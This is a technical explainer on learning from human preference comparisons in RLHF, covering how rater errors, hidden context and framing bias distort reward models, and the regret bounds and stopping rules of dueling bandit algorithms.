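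The Borda winner can also be the better choice. The probabilities in the example with A and B would arise if 51% of people ranked A first, the other 49% ranked it last, and 90% of each group preferred B to C. Only about 5% of people would then rank B last, so a developer who wants to avoid replies that many users dislike would do better with B. A's majority is also so thin that raters would need to compare A with B nearly 10,000 times to bring the margin of error down to one percentage point. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, the drawback of favouring compromise is that models can come to feel like "the safe average".

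Another defence relies on developers collecting only one label per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF picks the Condorcet winner when a single rater labels each pair. An option that beats all the others then has a win rate of 100%, so it must also have the highest average. But the winner in the labels may not be the winner in the population. In the example with A and B, if each pair had one label, A would beat both rivals only 26% of the time and B would beat both 44% of the time.

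A reward model is hardest to justify on questions that divide people into groups with different values, because a single score can hide a cycle or a narrow majority. Developers could check how often this happens by having many raters rank the same replies. The combined rankings would show any majority cycles and how often the reply with the highest average win rate loses a direct vote to another reply.

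## Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A learner has only recorded choices to learn from, and some of those choices are wrong. More data removes some kinds of error but not others. An error here is a recorded choice that differs from the one the rater would have made under the conditions the developer cares about, such as a neutral question and enough time to read both replies. The true choice probability p is the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B under those conditions.

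### How researchers model mistakes

The simplest assumption is that raters slip equally often on every question. In the Bradley–Terry model, slips become more common as the options get closer in value. The same is true in an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, where each option's value varies along a bell curve and people choose whichever is higher at the time. Raters may also differ in how reliable they are. Errors can also be persistent, meaning that a rater repeats the same mistake whenever the question returns, or directional, meaning that the mistakes favour one kind of option.

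In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated raters from several of these assumptions to test algorithms that learn from comparisons of robot movements. Each rater has access to the true reward but departs from perfect choice in one way.

| Kind of error | Simulated rater in *B-Pref* | Does asking the same person again help? | Does asking other people help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Reverses 10% of its answers | Yes | Yes |
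| Higher rate for close pairs | Follows the Bradley–Terry model | Yes | Yes |
| Rate that differs by rater | None | Yes | Yes, unless reliability goes with taste |
| Persistent | Gives more weight to the end of a clip | No | Yes, if their mistakes differ |
| Directional | Gives more weight to the end of a clip | No | No, if they share the bias |

The rater in the last two rows is short-sighted. It counts a reward ten steps before the end of a clip only 35% as much as the same reward at the end. This rater is deterministic, so it repeats the same errors, which favour clips that end well. Two other simulated raters make no mistakes but sometimes decline to choose. One calls close pairs equal, and the other skips pairs in which neither clip is good.

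The algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested often did poorly with raters who gave wrong labels at random. On a hard walking task, though, the algorithms learned more from raters who sometimes declined to choose than from a perfect rater who always chose. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, used the same rater settings to add noise to the labels of up to 100 simulated users.

### What human choices rule out

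A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because the students in Agranov and Ortoleva's lottery experiments wavered far more on hard questions than on easy ones. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, call a constant rate "inadequate in most circumstances", citing an experiment from 1998. Christiano and colleagues made a safer assumption by adding their 10% of random answers to the Bradley–Terry model, so the predicted error rate still rises for close pairs.

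The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models do better, but they also make an assumption that people violate, which is that the noise in someone's judgement of an option is the same whatever the alternative. Butler and colleagues tested this with 138 students, who chose repeatedly between each of two bets and a series of alternatives. One bet was a 25% chance of £40 and the other a safer chance of £10. Choices about the safer bet seemed less noisy than choices about the riskier one when the alternatives were sure amounts of money, but noisier when they were small chances of £60.

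Changing attitudes to risk could explain this. A person's caution on a given day hardly affects a choice between a safe bet and a sure amount, but it strongly affects a choice between a long shot and a sure amount. Similarly, a rater whose taste for detail varies might compare two short answers consistently but waver between a short answer and a long one.

The evidence supports the remaining assumptions, at least in some settings. Hey's results suggest that some people answer more reliably than others. Many of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants chose against their own valuations every time they were asked, so repeating the question didn't correct whichever answer was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman's disease programs show that wording can shift answers strongly in one direction.

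### Why random flips leave the winner unchanged

Suppose an independent error reverses each answer with probability ε. A then appears as the winner in the record if the rater chose A and no error occurred, or if the rater chose B and an error did occur. The recorded choice probability q is therefore

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

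The recorded gap is (1 − 2ε) times the true gap Δ. This factor is positive as long as the error rate ε is below one half, so the majority stays on the same side. If raters truly prefer A 70% of the time, an error rate of 10% lowers the recorded share to 66%, and a rate of 40% lowers it to 54%. At 50% the labels contain no information, and beyond that the recorded majority favours the wrong option. The main drawback of a smaller gap is that the learner needs more comparisons to detect it.

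The same result holds for larger sets of options if ε is the same for every pair. No majority changes direction, so a Condorcet winner is still the winner. If the data cover all pairs equally, every average win rate moves towards one half by the same factor, so the Borda order doesn't change either. The von Neumann mixture also stays the same, because all the pairwise margins shrink by the same factor.

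Random label errors distort the sizes of the differences more than the ranking. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, so that A beats C 98.8% of the time. Flipping 10% of labels at random changes these figures to 82%, 82% and 89%. A Bradley–Terry model that fits the first two would predict 95% for A against C. No set of scores fits all three, although the ranking is still correct.

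### Random errors that don't cancel

Errors that are random within each pair can still change the result if they are more common in some pairs than in others. Suppose A is a long, technical reply, and raters lose concentration when reading it. They reverse 30% of their answers on pairs that include A but make no mistakes when they compare B with C.

| | True probability | Recorded probability |
|---|---|---|
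| A over B | 55% | 52% |
| A over C | 83% | 63% |
| B over C | 80% | 80% |
| A's average win rate | 69% | 58% |
| B's average win rate | 62.5% | 64% |

A still wins both of its comparisons, so an algorithm that looks for a Condorcet winner would pick A. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank B first, because B has the higher average win rate. More labels wouldn't fix this. The errors favour neither reply within any pair, but overall they put replies that are hard to judge at a disadvantage.

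Differences between raters can cause the same problem. If raters' error rates are unrelated to their preferences, a group with mixed error rates behaves like one in which everyone has the average rate. But suppose 60% of raters prefer A and reverse 30% of their answers, while the other 40% prefer B and never make mistakes. The share of labels for A is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, so B wins even though most raters prefer A. The more consistent raters have more influence on the result, and weighting raters by their consistency would strengthen this effect.

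Persistent errors can still cancel out, because they need not all be in the same direction. If one rater misreads a reply and always picks the wrong one, asking them ten times gives ten wrong labels, but nine other raters may outvote the mistake. A reward model trained on many pairs can also average out one-off misreadings, as long as they have nothing in common that the model could learn. Persistent errors are a bigger problem for algorithms that sort a fixed set of options by repeating the same questions.

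### When the errors lean one way

For directional errors, the flip rate depends on which option the rater prefers. Let a be the chance that a rater who prefers A gets recorded as choosing B, and b the chance of the opposite error. The recorded probability becomes

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a + b is below 1, A wins the recorded vote only when

p > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b)

If the error rate is the same for both options, A needs more than 50% of the true preferences to get a majority of the labels. If 20% of preferences for A are wrongly recorded as B, and no preferences for B are recorded as A, then A needs more than 62.5%. A true majority of 60% for A would therefore appear in the data as a majority for B, although only 12% of the labels are wrong.

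A mixture of framings has the same effect without anyone making a slip. Suppose raters choose A 70% of the time when a question is put in one way, and 40% of the time when it is put in another. If a share w of the data comes from the framing that favours A, the recorded share for A is

0.7w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.3w

An even mix of the two framings gives A 55%, so A wins. If four fifths of the data come from the framing that favours B, A falls to 46% and loses. The winner changes when w, the share of data from the framing that favours A, falls below one third. That share may depend only on which version of a form most raters happened to use.

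If the developer considers the framing that favours A to be the right one, collecting more data in the same proportions makes the wrong result more likely. With 100 comparisons and a true recorded share of 46%, A wins a majority by chance about one time in five. With 1,000 comparisons, that happens about one time in 200, and with 10,000 it almost never happens. The confidence interval around 46% narrows as data is added, but it measures only the uncertainty from sampling, so it does not reveal the error.

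Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, including the framing of the question, the rater's identity and the day of the week. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate across hidden contexts, provided pairs are sampled evenly. A framing that makes raters favour long replies therefore raises the average win rate of every long reply, and so its score from the reward model.

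Real data contain such mixtures. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, some raters looked for the more helpful reply and others looked for the less harmful one. When developers pool the two sets, the reward model's training data don't show which instruction a rater followed. A reply that complies with a dangerous request might win under one instruction and lose under the other, so its score depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the developers collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number, and it detected the conflict without any information about which instruction each rater followed. When developers know the instruction, recording it with each label is simpler.

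### Could distress bias a whole workforce?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the raters' condition could be a hidden context. People who label data for AI companies may read about violence, abuse and suicide for hours, often with low pay and little support. The paper argues that sustained distress could make raters favour replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

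The arithmetic is the same as in the framing example. If a fraction f of labels come from distressed raters, and distress raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the recorded share rises by fδ. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53% to 47%. That adds about 0.12 to the score difference between the two replies. Training can then magnify the effect. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds would be 3.3 times as high.

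The shift would remain even if raters were distressed independently of one another, because it depends on the average direction of their errors. Shared conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference data, so the 0.1 is also only an illustration.

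The paper proposes an audit but does not demonstrate the effect. Its evidence that data work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI replies. The paper also does not show that distress changed anyone's labels. The audit would measure how models respond to 200 prompts about subjects such as grief, loneliness and ordinary facts. If some models were unusually comforting on the distressing prompts, the developer could have chosen this deliberately. A direct test would have to follow individual raters and check whether their preferences change as they see more disturbing material, which requires records that companies don't publish.

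Developers usually check a reward model against labels they held back from training. If the same raters supplied those labels under the same conditions, the reward model could match them well and still contain the bias. A company could run a better check by giving some of the same comparisons to rested raters.

### Why some randomness is useful

Even if raters never made mistakes, their choices would show the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. Suppose raters always choose A over B and B over C. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do scores of 100, 2 and 1.

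The difference matters when a decision involves risk. For example, a developer might be able to replace a model that always gives reply B with one that gives A half the time and C half the time. Knowing only that raters prefer A to B and B to C, the developer can't tell whether this is an improvement. But if raters choose A over B 55% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts A only 0.2 above B and C 2.9 below B, so the change would make the replies worse on average.

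Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. With unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise narrow down the reward further than comparisons without noise. The researchers stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise. Errors help only if their rate depends on the gap in reward between the two options. If raters instead erred 5% of the time on every pair, A would beat B and B would beat C 95% of the time, however large or small the gaps were.

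Even then, the estimated distances depend on the assumed formula. Suppose one reply beats a rival 73% of the time and another beats the same rival 99% of the time. The second reply's lead over the rival is 4.6 times as large as the first's under the Bradley–Terry model, but 3.8 times as large under Thurstone's model with equal noise for every reply. Both formulas give the same order, and telling which fits better requires very large amounts of data on lopsided pairs. With only one label per pair, a reward model also has to estimate the rates from similar pairs.

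Systematic mistakes can also reveal preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, so watching them reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed tries to overtake first and goes off the road, while one who doesn't care merges. In small simulated worlds, almost every type of bias the researchers tried, at some strength, made preferences easier to infer, provided the learner knew exactly how the bias worked.

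Uncertainty about the facts can help too, even if the person makes no mistakes. Laidlaw (2021) shows in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that people's preferences are easier to identify from decisions with more uncertain outcomes. For example, every doctor treats a patient who is certainly ill and sends home one who is certainly healthy. Only the doubtful cases show how a doctor weighs a missed illness against an unnecessary treatment.

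### When the model of the rater is wrong

All of these benefits depend on having the right model of how people choose. Chan and colleagues also tested learners that assumed random noise when the person had a systematic bias. These learners sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the person's behaviour and kept their starting assumptions. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they haven't looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes random noise infers that the distant reward isn't worth much. Assuming the right type of bias was often enough to avoid such poor results, even if the learner had the strength of the bias wrong.

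A learner can also get the amount of noise wrong. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, add a reliability parameter β to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

A higher β means the rater makes fewer mistakes. The researchers found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. For example, suppose B is better by 2 points, but the rater picks A. With β = 1, the chance of that mistake is 12%, so a mistake is still a plausible explanation for the choice. With β = 5, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so almost any other explanation will fit better, including that A is better.

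Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β by first asking people to make choices according to a known reward. In simulations, this improved learning from people who were short-sighted or who judged an experience by its best moment, but not from people who were too optimistic. In a study with seven people, estimating β helped when they demonstrated a task with awkward controls, but made little difference for comparisons because they nearly always answered those correctly.

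If a reward model is trained only on comparisons, a single β shared by all raters has no effect on the ranking, because doubling β and halving all the scores gives the same predictions. β matters more when raters differ in reliability, or when a developer combines comparisons with other kinds of feedback.

No model of human choice will ever be exactly right, so it also matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when a reward is learned from demonstrations, even a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, make the reward badly wrong. But the proof relies on a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions that appear in the data and nowhere else, which is unlikely in practice.

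Their more encouraging result assumes that the probability of an action changes smoothly with the reward and has a single, clearly defined peak. If c measures how sharp that peak is, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × difference between real and assumed behaviour

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Halving it halves the bound, so a better model of people gives a stronger guarantee. The researchers checked this with ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model came closer to how these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell. This doesn't contradict the findings of Chan and colleagues, whose learners used the wrong model of how people made decisions and so started much further from the truth.

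When a model of comparisons is slightly wrong, its estimates are furthest off for pairs in which one reply is strongly preferred. Suppose raters record the opposite choice by mistake on 5% of all questions, and a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model that ignores this. For a pair with a true choice probability of 60%, the recorded share is 59%, and the estimated score difference is 0.36 instead of 0.41. For a pair with a true probability of 99%, the recorded share is 94%, and the estimate is 2.8 instead of 4.6. The better reply still gets the higher score in both pairs, but the model underestimates the score difference by only 10% in the first pair and by about 40% in the second.

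## Regret: what noisy answers cost a learner

When random mistakes are equally common in every pair, they shrink the gap between two options but don't change the winner, so a learner can overcome them by collecting more answers. The harm they do depends on how close the options are and on what the learner loses while finding out which is better.

The standard model for studying regret from noisy answers is the dueling bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner picks two of N options, a person chooses between them, and the learner sees only which one won. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, because in an older version of the problem a gambler plays one machine at a time and sees what it pays. A search engine can compare two ranking algorithms this way by mixing their results on one page and recording which algorithm's result the user clicks first. In the basic model, choice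 probabilities never change, answers are independent, and one option, the Condorcet winner, is more likely than not to beat each of the others.

### Four ways to count the loss

Regret is a learner's total loss compared with always using the best option. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, count it in two ways. In each round, strong regret is 1 unless the learner compares the best option with itself, while weak regret is 1 only if neither of the two options compared is the best.

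Both also have versions that take account of how bad the options are, which Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022) define in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*. If the best option beats the two options in a round by gaps of Δ₁ and Δ₂, then

weighted strong regret = (Δ₁ + Δ₂) / 2

weighted weak regret = the smaller of Δ₁ and Δ₂

The best option has a gap of 0 to itself. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 75% of the time, so that B's gap is 0.10 and C's is 0.25. A short run of four comparisons might look like this:

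| Comparison | Strong | Weak | Weighted strong | Weighted weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with C | 1 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| A with C | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| A with B | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A with A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

These totals don't depend on who won each round. The learner can't calculate them, because it doesn't know that A is the best. Researchers use regret to judge algorithms from the outside.

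Comparing A with itself teaches the learner nothing, but it represents deciding to stop experimenting and give people only the best option. Strong regret suits the search engine, whose users get the best page when every result comes from the better algorithm. Weak regret suits a food delivery app that recommends two restaurants, because customers are happy as long as their favourite is one of the two.

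Neither may suit a developer who pays raters to compare replies before a release. The raters cost the same whether the replies are good or bad, and what matters is the developer's final choice. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, measure this by simple regret, or how far the final recommendation falls short of the best option. In their example of a trial for a severe disease, the total loss matters because every patient who gets a bad treatment suffers. In their other example, a cosmetics company tests several creams before selling one, and only needs to pick the right cream.

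### How many answers settle one pair

Suppose people choose A over B with probability p = 1/2 + Δ, and the learner collects n independent answers and goes with the majority. On average, A's share of the answers is 1/2 + Δ, so the majority can be wrong only if the share falls short of this by at least Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of that:

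P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2nΔ²)

To keep the risk below δ, it is therefore enough to collect

n = ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²)

answers. For a risk of 5%, ln 20 is about 3, which gives n ≈ 1.5/Δ². The inequality covers every case and so asks for more answers than a majority vote really needs, as the table shows.

| Choice probability | Gap | Answers that guarantee a 5% risk | Answers really needed | Guarantee if a further 20% of labels are flipped |
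|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 24 | 9 | 67 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 150 | about 65 | 417 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 600 | about 270 | 1,665 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of answers needed, but cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% multiplies it by only 2.3.

The last column follows from the earlier result that flipping a share ε of labels multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ε. With 20% flipped, the gap shrinks to 0.6 of its size, and the learner needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many answers. At 10% the factor is 1.6, and at 40% it is 25. These figures apply only to independent errors, because repeating a question doesn't remove an error that recurs each time.

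No method can avoid the 1/Δ² growth, even one more sophisticated than counting votes. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves this by bounding how well any rule can distinguish a pair with a gap of Δ from an evenly matched pair. Each answer carries little information, so after n answers the probability of any particular verdict differs between the two cases by at most 2Δ√n. A rule that is right 99% of the time in both cases needs a difference of 0.98, which requires at least 0.24/Δ² answers, or 24 when the choice probability is 60%. The true number is considerably higher, but it also grows as 1/Δ².

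### Why close calls cost less than they seem to

When a pair takes many answers to separate, choosing the wrong option does little harm. In weighted strong regret, each comparison of the best option with a rival adds Δ/2 to the loss. Multiplying this by 1.5/Δ² answers gives a total loss of 0.75/Δ, which is 3 for a choice probability of 75%, 7.5 for 60% and 15 for 55%. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the number of answers but only doubles the loss. Flipped labels multiply both the number of answers and the loss by 2.8, because each comparison still adds as much loss as before.

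The unweighted version doesn't reduce the loss for close pairs either. It adds 1 for every comparison with a rival, so halving the gap quadruples the total loss.

When the gap Δ is very small, the weighted loss is also limited by the number of rounds T, because even a learner that always uses the worse option loses only Δ per round, or ΔT in total. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner facing a gap of 0.001 can lose at most 10, although separating the pair would take about 1.5 million answers. The loss is largest at an intermediate gap, where ΔT equals 0.75/Δ. For 10,000 rounds, this gap is about 0.009 and the loss is √(0.75T), or about 87. Worst-case regret therefore grows with the square root of T, so four times as many rounds would double it, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

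This sketch ignores the 5% of cases in which the learner picks the wrong option. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a fuller version for N options. For any threshold g, options with gaps below g add at most gT to the regret in total, and each of the others adds about log(T)/g. The two parts are about equal when g is √(N log(T)/T), which makes the total regret about √(NT log T).

That argument applies to bandits in which the learner sees the payoff of one option at a time. For comparisons, Saha and Gaillard (2022) prove in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* that one algorithm keeps expected weighted strong regret below 4√(NT) + 1, a bound without the logarithm. With ten options, this limits the average loss per round to about 0.13 over 10,000 rounds and 0.013 over a million.

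Only the constant in the √(NT) bound can be improved. Suppose one of N options is better than the others, which are identical, by a gap Δ of about √(N/T). Finding it takes about 1/Δ² answers per option, or N/Δ² in total, which is about T. The learner therefore cannot reliably identify the best option within T rounds. It picks a worse one in a constant fraction of them, so its loss is proportional to ΔT, or √(NT).

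### Why the loss never quite stops growing

The worst case assumes a gap that shrinks as the run gets longer. If the options are fixed, their gaps are too, and a good algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

The logarithm appears because a fixed risk of error is too high for a long run. A learner that settles on the wrong option 5% of the time loses 0.05ΔT on average, which grows in proportion to T. To prevent this, the learner must cut the risk to about 1/T. Setting δ = 1/T in the formula for one pair gives ln(T)/(2Δ²) comparisons for each rival. If A beats B 60% of the time, that is 460 comparisons for a run of 10,000 rounds and 691 for a run of a million.

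Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, prove that a learner that compares B only with A needs at least this many comparisons in the long run if it is to do well for any group of people. Suppose it made half as many, about 230 in 10,000 rounds. Imagine a second group, who slightly prefer B to A and to everything else. By chance, this group would produce a record like the first group's with a probability of roughly exp(−2nΔ²), which here equals 1/√T, or 1 in 100. After seeing such a record, the learner would leave B out of almost every later round, even though B is now the best option. Its average loss for the second group would therefore grow like T × 1/√T, or √T, which is much faster than a logarithm.

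An algorithm that always picks A has no regret if A happens to be the best option, so the proof has to exclude algorithms that do well only by luck. Komiyama and colleagues consider only algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem with a Condorcet winner. They also show that the limit stays the same if the learner knows in advance that the options form a single ranking.

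However, a learner can rule out an option by comparing it with something other than the best one, and this sometimes leads to less regret. In one example from Komiyama and colleagues, A beats B, C and D 60% of the time each, but B beats C, C beats D and D beats B 90% of the time. Ruling out B by comparing it with A adds about 2.5 ln T of regret. Comparing B with D adds twice as much regret per round but takes far fewer rounds, so the total is only about 0.27 ln T. The cycle among the weaker options would be a problem for a reward model, but it reduces this learner's regret by a factor of about nine.

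Saha and Gaillard's algorithm comes within a constant factor of the logarithmic limit whenever comparing rivals with the best option rules them out with the least regret. The main term of its regret guarantee is the sum over rivals of 4 ln T divided by each rival's gap. If an adversary changes some of the recorded answers and the changes add up to C, the guarantee rises by at most 2C. A limited number of directional errors therefore adds a limited amount of regret. But if a constant share of all labels is wrong, C grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes useless.

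Weak regret can avoid logarithmic growth. Once the learner has the best option in one of its two places, it can test challengers in the other without adding regret. It then incurs regret only when a run of bad luck displaces the best option, which it can make increasingly rare as evidence builds up. Chen and Frazier found the first algorithm whose expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. With ten options and no choice probability between 40% and 60%, the limit is 7,750 rounds. The limit grows with N², where N is the number of options, but Wang and Ding (2026) have since reduced this to N in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*.

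### A low total loss or a reliable recommendation

An algorithm that keeps its total loss low is not the best one for making a final recommendation, because it soon stops testing options that look bad and so has little evidence with which to correct an early mistake. If A beats each of ten rivals 60% of the time, 460 comparisons with one rival leave a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that the majority is wrong. Dividing 10,000 rounds evenly among the rivals would instead give each one 1,000 comparisons with A and lower that limit to about 2 in a billion.

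Bubeck and colleagues prove more generally that, for bandits with payoffs, the smaller the total loss an algorithm guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be in the long run. If the total loss grows like log T, simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of T, whereas testing every option equally often makes it shrink exponentially. They note that in short or moderate runs, algorithms designed for a low total loss sometimes recommend better options than equal testing does.

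Close rivals matter more for identifying the best option than for limiting regret. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the difficulty of identifying the best option depends on the sum of 1/Δ² over the rivals, while the logarithmic regret bounds depend on the sum of 1/Δ. If two rivals have gaps (Δ) of 0.05 and 0.25, the closer one accounts for 83% of the regret but 96% of the difficulty of identification. A developer who only wants to know the winner should therefore spend nearly the whole labelling budget on the closest contenders.

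The conflict is milder under weak regret, because the learner can use one place in each comparison for its favourite and the other for testing. Wang and Ding give a procedure that identifies the winner with a chosen level of confidence while keeping weak regret finite. They prove that, in the worst case, identifying the winner takes a number of comparisons proportional to N ln(1/δ)/Δ².

### When preferences change during learning

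So far, a wrong answer has meant a departure from a fixed preference. But preferences can change, and a person who used to prefer A and now prefers B has answered correctly both times. A learner that treated the change as an error would average it away. If people choose A 90% of the time in the first half of a run and 30% in the second, A wins the pooled vote with 60%, although most people now want B. A learner can reduce noise by collecting more answers, but after preferences change it also has to discard old ones.

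The usual definition of regret can miss this problem completely. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example in which A always beats B in the first half of the run and always loses to B in the second. A learner that uses only A has no total regret compared with always using either option, because B's losses to A in the first half cancel its wins in the second. Yet the learner gives people the wrong option half the time. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best option in each round, so the learner's regret is 0.5 in every round of the second half, or 250 over a run of 1,000 rounds.

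No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences change without limit. If a coin toss decided each round whether everyone preferred A or B, past answers would be useless and any choice would lose 0.25 per round on average. The guarantees therefore depend on how much preferences change, which researchers measure in two main ways. One counts switches, the rounds in which any choice probability changes. The other, total variation, adds up the largest change in any choice probability from each round to the next. Kolpaczki and colleagues give the examples of a listener whose taste in music drifts with the seasons and an account that passes abruptly from one user to another. If a probability falls from 70% to 40%, the total variation is 0.3 whether it falls in one jump or in 300 small steps, but the jump counts as one switch and the steps count as 300.

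Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove bounds for both. If the run consists of S stretches with constant preferences, or has a total variation of V, dynamic regret is at most of the order of

√(SNT) for switches

V^(1/3) N^(1/3) T^(2/3) for total variation

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

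The first bound is the regret a learner would have if it started again after every switch. Each of the S stretches lasts T/S rounds on average and adds about √(NT/S), for a total of about √(SNT). Four equal stretches therefore produce twice as much regret as one stretch over the same number of rounds. The second bound comes from a learner that starts again every L rounds. Relearning adds about T√(N/L) in total, and relying on outdated answers adds about LV. A larger L reduces the regret from relearning but increases the regret from outdated answers, and choosing L so that the two are about equal gives the bound.

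Saha and Gupta's algorithm reaches these rates only if S or V is given in advance. Without S, its regret bound for switches worsens to S√(NT), which is four times as large for four stretches as for one. Kleine Buening and Saha removed this requirement and also stopped counting changes that leave the best option the same. For example, if A has a 55% chance of beating B or C in every round, while B and C take turns beating each other, preferences change in every round but A remains the best option. Their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the product of T and the number of changes in the best option, and it doesn't need that number in advance.

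Even a change in the best option may be harmless if the old favourite remains nearly as good. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) ask whether a learner's regret could depend on the number of significant shifts rather than the number of all shifts. A shift is significant once every option has, over some period, built up dynamic regret of at least √(N × the length of that period). Until then, at least one option is safe to use throughout.

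They prove that a Condorcet winner in every round is not enough to make this possible. In their example, a coin toss decides for each round whether A is certain to beat C or certain to lose to it. B always loses narrowly to the better of the two and narrowly beats the worse, so B is safe and no significant shift ever occurs. But over many rounds, each option wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so a learner can't tell from the record that B is the safe one. Always choosing B would work here but fail if A and B swapped roles, and the record would look the same. Any algorithm loses at least T/8 in some arrangement of this kind.

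This doesn't contradict Saha and Gupta's bounds. Preferences in the example change about every other round, so S is close to T/2 and their bound allows a loss that large.

An algorithm can track significant shifts if preferences satisfy both strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality in every round. The triangle inequality requires that, for any three ranked options, the gap between the first and third is no larger than the sum of the other two gaps. The example violates this inequality because A and C are 0.5 apart while B is almost level with both. Under both conditions, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves regret of about √(NT) when there are no significant shifts. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of shifts, which the algorithm again doesn't need to know in advance.

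The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, but people's choices between replies may not. For instance, choices involving a reply and its misspelt copy can violate strong stochastic transitivity, so this guarantee may not hold for a learner that chooses among near-copies while tastes are changing.

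## Finding the best option by repeated comparison

Suppose a developer has eight versions of a chatbot and wants to release the one that raters like best. For now, assume that preferences are stable, errors are independent, one version beats all the others, and every gap is at least 0.1. The developer needs a rule for when to stop comparing two versions and a plan for which versions to compare.

### When to stop comparing two options

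A developer who knows the smallest gap can fix the number of answers in advance. One who doesn't might keep collecting answers until one option has a statistically significant lead. This is unreliable because the share of wins drifts by chance. Even if two options are equally good, someone who checks after every answer will eventually find the share outside a band designed for a single check.

Wang and Ding use a wider band that allows for repeated checking. Their test stops after n answers if the share of wins differs from one half by more than

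c(n) = √( ln(2n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) )

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the share is this far from the true choice probability after exactly n answers is at most δ/(n(n + 1)). Over all n, these limits (δ/2, δ/6, δ/12, ...) add up to δ. The test can pick the wrong option only if the share is off by this much at some point, so the chance of a wrong pick is at most δ however long the test runs.

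The band narrows as answers accumulate, so the test is short for clear pairs and long for close ones. With a risk of 1 in 60, it compares with a fixed number of answers as follows:

| Choice probability | Answers if the gap is known | Typical length of the test if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 38 |
| 75% | 33 | 115 |
| 60% | 205 | 923 |

If two options are exactly tied, the test will probably never end.

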